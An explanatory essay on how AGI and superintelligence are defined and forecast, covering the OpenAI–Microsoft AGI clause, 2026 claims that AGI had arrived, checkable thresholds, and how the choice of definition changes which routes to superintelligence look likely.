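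The stronger question may be both too hard and too easy. A system that outperformed every scientist but couldn't control a robot would fail because it couldn't assemble the model Ferrari. Yet Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the first system to pass wouldn't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders had very little at stake, so the 76% is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. The creator's example is a rigid model that passes all the tests but can't develop new abilities.

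### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, AGI also had a legal meaning. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late.

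Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's charter. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours worked, wages paid or kinds of job, so an AI that could do all office work but no manual work might meet it by one of these measures and not by another.

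The $100 billion test came from a later agreement, in 2023. Willison cites a report that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. The condition was an ability to generate profits, so until the money came in, somebody would still have had to estimate how much a system could earn, which makes the test less exact than it looks.

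In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 if the panel hadn't verified AGI by then. The experts would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process hadn't changed.

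Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI gave up on the idea. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence lasts through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concludes that the clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same.

Replacing AGI with dates and a sum of money was probably sensible, since an accountant can check both. Forecasters can't do the same, because they want to predict the arrival of AGI itself. They can still copy the better parts of the 2025 version by naming a judge and setting a final date.

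### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, little more than four months after the clause ended. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Greg Brockman told journalists that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would agree on, but that it hadn't happened like that at all. AGI Society quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

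Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips on which OpenAI trains its models, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents.

Neither man named a test. Experts who had a criterion in mind reached different conclusions:

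- Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.
- Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was asking whether it matched *all* human cognitive abilities, whereas OpenAI's charter only requires "most" valuable work.
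- Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.
- Joscha Bach, another pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from much less text than a human reads.
- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came when AI began to master language. He and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in 2023.

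AGI Society tried to make the question more concrete by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its list starts with Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. The only evidence on either test came from earlier GPT models. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities. Astra's published results ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark to 41.4% on AutomationBench. AGI Society notes that the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model, so it isn't direct evidence of what Astra can do.

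The comparison is a good guide to what was missing from the evidence, but we can't reach a verdict without a rule for combining the tests. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed such a rule, under which success at eight or more of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus used their list in reply to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions".

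Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus in turn of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, and several of the tasks on his other list look more like tests of superintelligence. That list came from an existing bet, so he didn't make it up for Astra. But someone who has endorsed two definitions can choose between them after seeing the results, even if both were public beforehand.

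Academics had made a similar claim in February 2026, when a comment article in *Nature* argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here* praised the article but preferred to say that "jagged" and "operational" AGI had arrived, meaning uneven, expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks, judged by what AI does rather than what it "is". He added that nobody requires a physicist to win a Nobel Prize before calling them intelligent.

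Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, thought the academics' definition of intelligence was loose and hazy, and recommended a reply by the philosopher Edward Feser, "No, AI does not have human-level intelligence". Duraisamy is right that human-level intelligence doesn't require matching the very best humans. But he and Briggs disagree about whether performance is the right thing to judge, so another benchmark result wouldn't resolve their disagreement. If someone had forecast human-level AI by 2026 without saying which sense they meant, we couldn't tell from this debate whether they were right.

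### Vagueness near the destination

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the pursuit of AGI to a road trip, where a vague destination does little harm until the travellers get close. Someone driving from New York to "the San Francisco area" can take much the same roads for most of the way whether the address is in Oakland or San Jose, but near the end they have to know which city it is in.

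Arguments about the definition of AGI became much more practical in 2026. When no AI could hold a conversation, it made no difference whether AGI meant doing most tasks or all of them, because no AI met either definition. Astra may do well enough to meet the first but not the second.

The comparison works only if the possible destinations are close together. If "out west" could mean either Denver or Honolulu, the travellers need to know which before they set off. In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts for two descriptions of human-level AI were 69 years apart, so the vagueness was already a problem for anyone quoting a date.

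### Dating superintelligence

The same difficulty will probably arise as AI approaches superintelligence. DeepMind's definition requires superhuman ability in "virtually all" domains, and people will disagree about which exceptions to allow. Superintelligence may even be harder to judge than AGI, because nobody can hold DeepMind's contest with the experts of 2010.

The dispute over definitions will last longer if AI improves slowly, so definitions matter most to forecasters who expect slow progress. Suppose the strictest definition of superintelligence requires 100 times as much of some measurable ability as the loosest. If that ability grows tenfold a year, AI will meet the strictest definition two years after the loosest, and the dispute will stop mattering. If it doubles every year, the gap will be more than six and a half years.

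Some forecasts of superintelligence count from the arrival of AGI, so they depend on how AGI is defined. The median forecast on Metaculus is that superintelligence will arrive 28.1 months after weak AGI. The table below adds that interval to several possible starting points.

| When AGI arrives | Date of AGI | 28.1 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's announcement | 2023 | Between May 2025 and April 2026 |
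| Release of GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2029 |
| Median for the weaker Metaculus question | September 2027 | January 2030 |
| Median for the stronger Metaculus question | November 2030 | March 2033 |

Only the third row uses the interval as Metaculus intended, and even that date is rough because it comes from adding two medians. But January 2030 is ten months before the median date for the stronger question, so the forecasts together imply that superintelligence will probably arrive before the first "general AI system". This could be because different people answered the questions (357 forecasters for the interval and about 1,900 for the stronger question), or because a superintelligence might still be unable to build the model Ferrari.

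Forecasters also disagree about the interval. The middle half of the forecasts runs from about 8 months to almost 10 years, a wider range than the one in the table. Agreeing on when AGI arrived would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty. The researchers in the 2023 survey were more cautious, although they counted from a much higher level of AI. Their median answers gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty.

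### Writing a threshold that people can check

A forecaster can start with a field in which answers are easy to verify. Here is a possible threshold for superhuman mathematics:

> Before 1 January 2031, a single AI system solves at least 30 of 50 open problems without human help, in at most 12 months and for at most $10 million. A named panel of mathematicians publishes the problems on 1 January 2028. A solution counts only if a specified proof-checking program accepts it.

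The words "a single AI system" rule out combining the achievements of different models. The limits on time, money and human help matter because the set-up can greatly change a result. Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's games in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The forecaster should also say how the forecast will be resolved if nobody attempts the problems. Otherwise it could stay open for years, like the one that depends on Montezuma's Revenge.

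The numbers are arbitrary, and another forecaster might prefer 40 problems out of 50, but that does no harm as long as everyone knows the number in advance. A forecast of superintelligence would need similar thresholds in many other fields, and a rule for how many of them AI has to meet. In fields where no program can mark the answers, such as running a company, a panel could compare the work of AI and human experts without knowing which was which.

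Even a carefully written threshold can fail if a system meets it without having the ability it was meant to test. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives an example from an early version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test flexible reasoning. With enough computing power, some models could generate all the possible answers and pick the one that fitted best. Before publishing a threshold, it helps to imagine the least impressive system that would pass and the most impressive one that would fail. If either result seems absurd, the conditions need more work.

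Tests also become less useful over time, often because the questions or answers get into the training data. Science News reports that OpenAI had helped pay for FrontierMath and had access to its problems while developing the model o3, so o3's score was hard to interpret. The panel in the example above avoids this by choosing problems that nobody has solved, but people or earlier AI systems might solve some of them before the attempt begins. The panel could keep a sealed list of replacements. Metaculus deals with ageing tests by accepting "sufficiently similar" ones, such as another model car of equal difficulty. This keeps the question usable but gives its administrators more to decide.

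The third common failure is to change the criteria after the event, or when it is already close. On the betting site Manifold, a user called RemNi set up several markets on AGI, including *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and later deleted the account. The moderators had to choose between two definitions after people had bet. One required an AI to pass an extreme Turing test, and the other required it to be able to take over a remote worker's job. Many people had bet against AGI because they thought RemNi wouldn't accept a Turing test. The moderator who summarised the problem had also bet heavily against AGI, and said so.

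Criteria can drift without anyone deciding to change them. According to Science News, AGI originally meant a machine that could do any human task, including fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most researchers narrowed this to tasks at a computer, and later to economically valuable ones, which made AGI easier to reach. Musser describes a drift in the other direction, in which each advance, such as victory at chess or Go, led the field to redraw the boundary between machines and humans. A forecaster who wants to use a better criterion can publish a new forecast and leave the old one to be judged as written.

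A single threshold can show whether an event happened by a certain date, but not whether the forecaster gave it a sensible probability. If someone says 70% and the event happens, 60% might still have been the better estimate. Telling 70% from 60% takes about a hundred independent questions, enough to make the ten-point difference about twice the typical variation from chance. It would take more questions about AI milestones, because they tend to arrive together. Forecasters can build a record sooner with many small thresholds, like the 39 separate tasks in the 2023 survey, than by waiting for AGI.

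## Checking whether the definition changes which route looks likely

A published threshold lets people check a forecast, but the forecaster still has to choose a definition, and that choice can change which route looks likely. Fletcher and Khan (2026) write in *Pathways to AGI* that the path could depend on whether AI has to match or exceed people, and whether it has to do so at all tasks, most tasks or only some. This could be because the definition influences what people build, or only because it determines which of the systems they build count as AGI.

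### A check with invented numbers

Forecasters can find out how much depends on the name with a short calculation:

1. Describe several ways things could stand by a certain date, in terms of what AI can do and how people built it. Don't use "AGI", "superintelligence" or "general intelligence".
2. Give each of these futures a probability. The futures mustn't overlap, and the probabilities must add up to 100%.
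3. Take a definition of superintelligence and mark the futures that meet it.
4. Divide the probability of each marked future by the total for all the marked futures. The result is that future's share of the cases in which superintelligence arrives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a rival definition, without touching the probabilities.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The last three columns show each future's share under three definitions.

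| What exists by the date | Probability | One system must excel everywhere | Collectives also count | Wide effects are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One much stronger system, from scaling | 20% | 67% | 33% | 24% |
| An organisation of millions of human-level systems | 30% | – | 50% | 35% |
| One much stronger system, from a new learning method | 10% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| Specialised superhuman services, with gaps | 25% | – | – | 29% |
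| None of these | 15% | – | – | – |
| **Chance of superintelligence** | | **30%** | **60%** | **85%** |

If the definition requires one system that excels in every domain, only the scaled system and the new learning method qualify, and scaling has 20 of their 30 points, or 67%. If collectives count, the organisation also qualifies and becomes the most likely route, with 50% of the qualifying points. If wide effects on the world are enough, specialised services qualify too, with 29%, and scaling falls to third place. The chance of superintelligence nearly triples from the strictest definition to the loosest, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the world stay the same.

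A definition sometimes fits only some versions of a future, so the forecaster has to split that future's row before applying it. DeepMind's definition of ASI suggests working perhaps ten times faster than a large group of experts, which an organisation of human-level systems might not manage. Suppose the organisation would be fast enough in cases worth only 10 of its 30 points, while both of the much stronger single systems would always be fast enough. The organisation's share then falls from 50% to 25%, and scaling leads again with 50%.

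Recursive self-improvement, one of DeepMind's four routes, has no row because it could lead to any of the first four futures. The forecaster can ask about it separately. Suppose AI does most of the research in 15 of the 20 points for scaling, 18 of the 30 for the organisation, 8 of the 10 for the new method and 15 of the 25 for the services. Those cases then make up 77%, 68% or 66% of the probability of superintelligence, depending on the definition. AI is therefore likely to do most of the research on the way to superintelligence under all three definitions, but scaling is the most likely route under only one.

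The check can't improve the probabilities. If they come from a proxy that favours one route, they will be biased towards it under every definition. Writing the probabilities down before looking at any definitions also helps, since the wording of a question can shift people's answers, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers.

### Dropping the word

This kind of relabelling can look like a disagreement about the future. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a way to tell them apart. He starts with a story from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means, because he passes to the north, east, south and west of it but never gets behind it. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

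Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. The dispute is at least partly about the world if they can, and usually just about the word if they can't. The exception is a word so basic that the language has no other way to state the dispute, as might happen if "good" were the only moral term. "Superintelligence" is unlikely to be such a word, because people routinely explain it using other words.

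Suppose Ana says that scaling is the most likely route to superintelligence and Ben says that collectives are. If both accept the probabilities in the table, banning the word ends their dispute. But if Ana thinks that a million copies of one system would mostly repeat one another's mistakes, while Ben expects them to divide up the work like the staff of a research institute, then they disagree about the world. Experiments with groups of agents could help show who is right.

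They could also give the two meanings separate names, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Superintelligence₁ has to be a single system, and superintelligence₂ can be a collective. Ana and Ben could then ask which is likely to come first, or which governments should prepare for, without arguing over which is really superintelligence.

The test can also expose a false agreement. Suppose Ana, using the probabilities in the table and counting collectives, puts the chance of superintelligence at 60%. Ben now counts only single systems, and his probabilities are 45% for the scaled system, 15% for the new method, 5% for the organisation, 20% for services and 15% for none of these. The first two add up to 60%, so his estimate matches Ana's. But Ana gives a much stronger single system only a 30% chance, so averaging their two estimates wouldn't mean much.

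Chalmers doesn't think people can always set words aside. The meaning of a word matters in a law or a contract, as it did when Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved "AGI". Fletcher and Khan give another example: Elon Musk's legal claim that GPT-4 and some of its successors were already a form of AGI. Forecasters can describe the systems without using the term, even though a court may have to rule on what it means.

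Some definitions of AGI rule out a route in advance. For example, if AGI must think by humanlike processes, scaling up a system that works differently can never lead to it, whatever the system achieves. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that whether humanlike results require humanlike processes is an empirical question, and that settling such questions by definition is bad practice. Dropping the word "AGI" lets us ask directly whether a system that works differently can do what people do.

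### Superintelligence as a set of services

Some writers think that a better concept of advanced AI should change the forecast. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single agent that rewrites itself. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many separate systems each perform a limited task for a client, such as translating text or designing aircraft, and one of the services is to develop new services. Some systems work out what the client wants and propose designs, and others build, test and monitor the result. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop new abilities, which belongs to the systems as a whole and not to any one of them.

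Drexler's argument about the route begins with the work of AI researchers, who develop training algorithms, write benchmarks, look for better network designs and design chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. AI could therefore take them over one by one, and progress could accelerate into an intelligence explosion without any self-improving agent. He thought that combining all these abilities in one agent would be harder and bring no compensating advantage, so he expected advanced services to arrive before AGI agents.

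Drexler also argued that standard definitions of superintelligence, including Good's and Bostrom's, confuse learning with competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts because they solve hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be intelligent in the second sense. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but a company can train an AI system and then sell a frozen version that no longer learns. A complete set of frozen services could therefore count as superintelligence for a forecaster who cares only about competence, but not for one who requires every system to keep learning.

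Drexler's prediction can be stated without the word "superintelligence": companies will automate AI research with many separate systems before anyone builds one agent that can do it all. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after his report, still accepts many parts of the model but argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to the post, Drexler's report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, of an economy in which developers train a new model from scratch for every task.

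One model can now translate, write code and analyse documents, so a better foundation model improves many services at once. This is a strong argument against the idea that services will come from separate specialised models, but a weaker one against Drexler's point about agents, because AI can still speed up a company's research without any system rewriting itself.

Suppose our forecaster accepts the reply and moves 10 points from specialised services to the scaled system. Scaling's share then rises under every definition, from 67% to 75% if one system must excel everywhere, from 33% to 43% if collectives count, and from 24% to 35% if wide effects are enough. Unlike the earlier changes, these come from the forecaster's new belief about the world.

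### AGI from many lesser systems

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI itself might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, and calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It sends a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

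Their main argument is economic. The most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates a market for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than a single system. How soon it arrives would depend partly on how easily businesses can connect agents and use them to replace human work. It could arrive gradually, or suddenly if someone built a much better program for distributing tasks.

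The definition of AGI matters a lot here, because requiring more breadth can make the collective route look more likely, as long as collectives count. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform *any* task that humans routinely perform, which is a hard standard for a single system with uneven abilities to meet. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each of three systems lacks two that both others have. No system qualifies alone, but the group might, since at least two of its members have each ability. If seven abilities were enough, each system would qualify without the group.

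This works only if the systems have different gaps. Tomašev and colleagues say the agents may be copies of one model, which would make them easier to coordinate, but copies also share weaknesses. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, and a thousand copies of either would have had the same problem. Giving copies different tools and instructions can make up for a missing tool, such as a search engine, but it is less clear that it can make up for a missing mental ability.

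The economic argument is also open to challenge because the cost of finding a specialised model and checking its work could outweigh the saving from using it. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain slightly cheaper even if the best general models become much cheaper. But if a specialist does a job for $0.80 and a general model does it for $1.00, search and checking costs of $0.30 would make the general model cheaper overall. Single systems have also improved quickly since the paper appeared. The paper put the time horizon of most models on software tasks at under three hours, and a model released two months later reached about 12 hours. Better models also improve networks, but they leave fewer gaps for a network to fill.

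Tomašev and colleagues admit that a patchwork AGI might not arrive at a clear moment. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. They concede that including people could make the hypothesis trivial, since people can supply whatever the AI lacks. Still, they would count a network as AGI "in a weaker sense" if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs. By that weaker standard, a network could get credit for the model Ferrari in the Metaculus question by paying somebody to assemble it.

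### Specialisation instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want the field to give up generality as a goal. They argue that even humans aren't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

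They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They don't define "useful", and say their argument doesn't depend on whether it means economic value or something else.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has to predict whether 0 or 1 comes next in a sequence that starts 1, 1, 1. Half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of prediction is right half the time. A program can do better only if it is built on correct assumptions about the sequences it will be given. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that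 a system built for one kind of problem will usually beat one that spreads the same resources over many. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its developers designed and trained it for that task.

The theorem supports less than this, because it concerns all possible problems, while the ones people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help. SAI also departs from generality less than it seems to, because a system that can learn to beat humans at everything they do is a very general learner.

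Demis Hassabis, with Musk's support, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that human brains are general in the way a computer is, because they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

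Much of this disagreement disappears if we ban the word "general". Both sides can accept that people learn many different things and that nobody could learn everything in a lifetime. The remaining question is whether one broad system or a set of specialists gets better results for the same money, which companies can test. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they are only arguing about semantics. They say that semantics matters when it defines the goal of a whole field, and that belief in human generality has led people to aim for mere imitations of humans.

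They also think that SAI points towards particular methods. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and another is world models, which let a system simulate what its actions would do. But self-supervised learning is also how developers pretrain GPT models, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI doesn't dictate a specific architecture. Their case against relying on today's language models depends more on a separate argument by LeCun about accumulating errors. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each step, its chance of getting through n steps correctly is

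(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success is about 37% for a task of 100 steps and 0.004% for one of 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models that notice and correct their mistakes can do much better, and the growth in time horizons suggests that they increasingly do.

The check separates the effect of the definition from this argument. Suppose superintelligence has to be a single system that learns new tasks quickly, and that the scaled system does so in only 10 of its 20 percentage points, while the new method always does. The new method's share then rises from 33% to 50%, but only because the definition excludes half of the scaled system's outcomes. The new method's own probability is still 10%, and a forecaster would need evidence to raise it, for instance that errors do accumulate.

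### Whether definitions steer research

The check holds the probabilities fixed while the definition changes. This is reasonable if only the forecaster uses the definition, but a company or funder that adopts a definition might build or fund something different because of it, which could change the probabilities.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions influence which projects attract investment. If researchers define AGI by its results, for example, they have less reason to study humanlike mental processes. The direct evidence for this is thin. They cite a researcher who said that, to his knowledge, nobody offered a grant in 2023 to study consciousness in AI. He may have missed some, and funders could have had other reasons. They also note that most benchmarks test one system working alone. They find it plausible that a focus on collective intelligence would have led to very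 different AI, but admit this is hard to picture.

Those who argue that a definition can steer AI development compare it with other standards. An engineering society introduced levels of driving automation to clarify communication, but critics argue that the levels also promoted a future of transport centred on automated cars. Social scientists have found that grades of grain and university rankings can change what they measure, because organisations adapt their work to them. These cases make steering plausible, though a ranking that affects a university's income probably has more influence than a sentence in an AI company's charter.

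*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* adds examples from the history of AI. The industry once invested heavily in expert systems, while neural networks were neglected for decades. Neural networks revived in the 2010s, partly because suitable chips happened to be available. These examples show that luck and fashion can influence research, but not that definitions can. The paper recommends replacing AGI with many specific goals and spreading computing power more evenly among them. It doesn't rule out that keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better could help. But it argues that people usually want AGI as a single unifying goal, which conflicts with pursuing many, and that the term would still attract hype.

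Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, make the boldest claim about money and policy, which is that promises of AGI help to motivate both Stargate, a huge American project to build AI infrastructure, and a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives had passed. When the investor Masayoshi Son helped to announce Stargate in January 2025, he said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". His remark shows that a backer used the idea to promote the project, but not that anyone would have invested less without it. Hanna and Bender also describe AGI as a vague term that suits the people who use it. If they are right, much of the term's influence on investment and policy comes from its lack of a definition.

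OpenAI and Google DeepMind define general intelligence differently, but both trained large language models, then taught them to reason and turned them into agents. Fletcher and Khan contrast OpenAI's "economically valuable work" with Google DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks", and think that a company's definition shapes what it prioritises. If that effect were strong, the two companies' methods would probably have differed more. Benchmarks may have a stronger influence, since they give researchers a number to improve.

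If steering does occur, the probabilities should reflect it. Suppose a major funder adopts learning speed as its goal, and this moves 5 percentage points from the scaled system to the new method, so that each has 15%. If the definition requires one system to excel everywhere, the new method's share again rises from 33% to 50%, but this time because the funder has changed what people are likely to build.

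### When "AGI" changes meaning within an argument

A word can also change its meaning from one step of an argument to the next. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI, noting that Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top engineers. Someone might build on this remark as follows (steps 2 and 3 are not hers):

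1. AGI is here, because AI can code as well as top engineers.
2. A company with AGI can make a million copies of it and run a research institute without people.
3. Companies can therefore already run such an institute, so collectives are the nearest route to superintelligence.

Steps 1 and 2 are each plausible, but only if "AGI" changes meaning between them. In step 1, an AGI is a system that codes at an expert level, but in step 2 it has to do every job in the institute, including choosing research questions and judging the results.

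If we replace "AGI" with its meaning in step 1, the mistake is clear. Step 2 becomes the claim that a company can run a whole research institute with a million copies of an expert programmer, which is doubtful given how poorly models did when METR asked them to design evaluations. If we use the step 2 meaning throughout, step 1 needs evidence about all the other jobs. A million expert programmers could still speed up AI research a great deal, but the institute would need people, or better AI, to do the rest.
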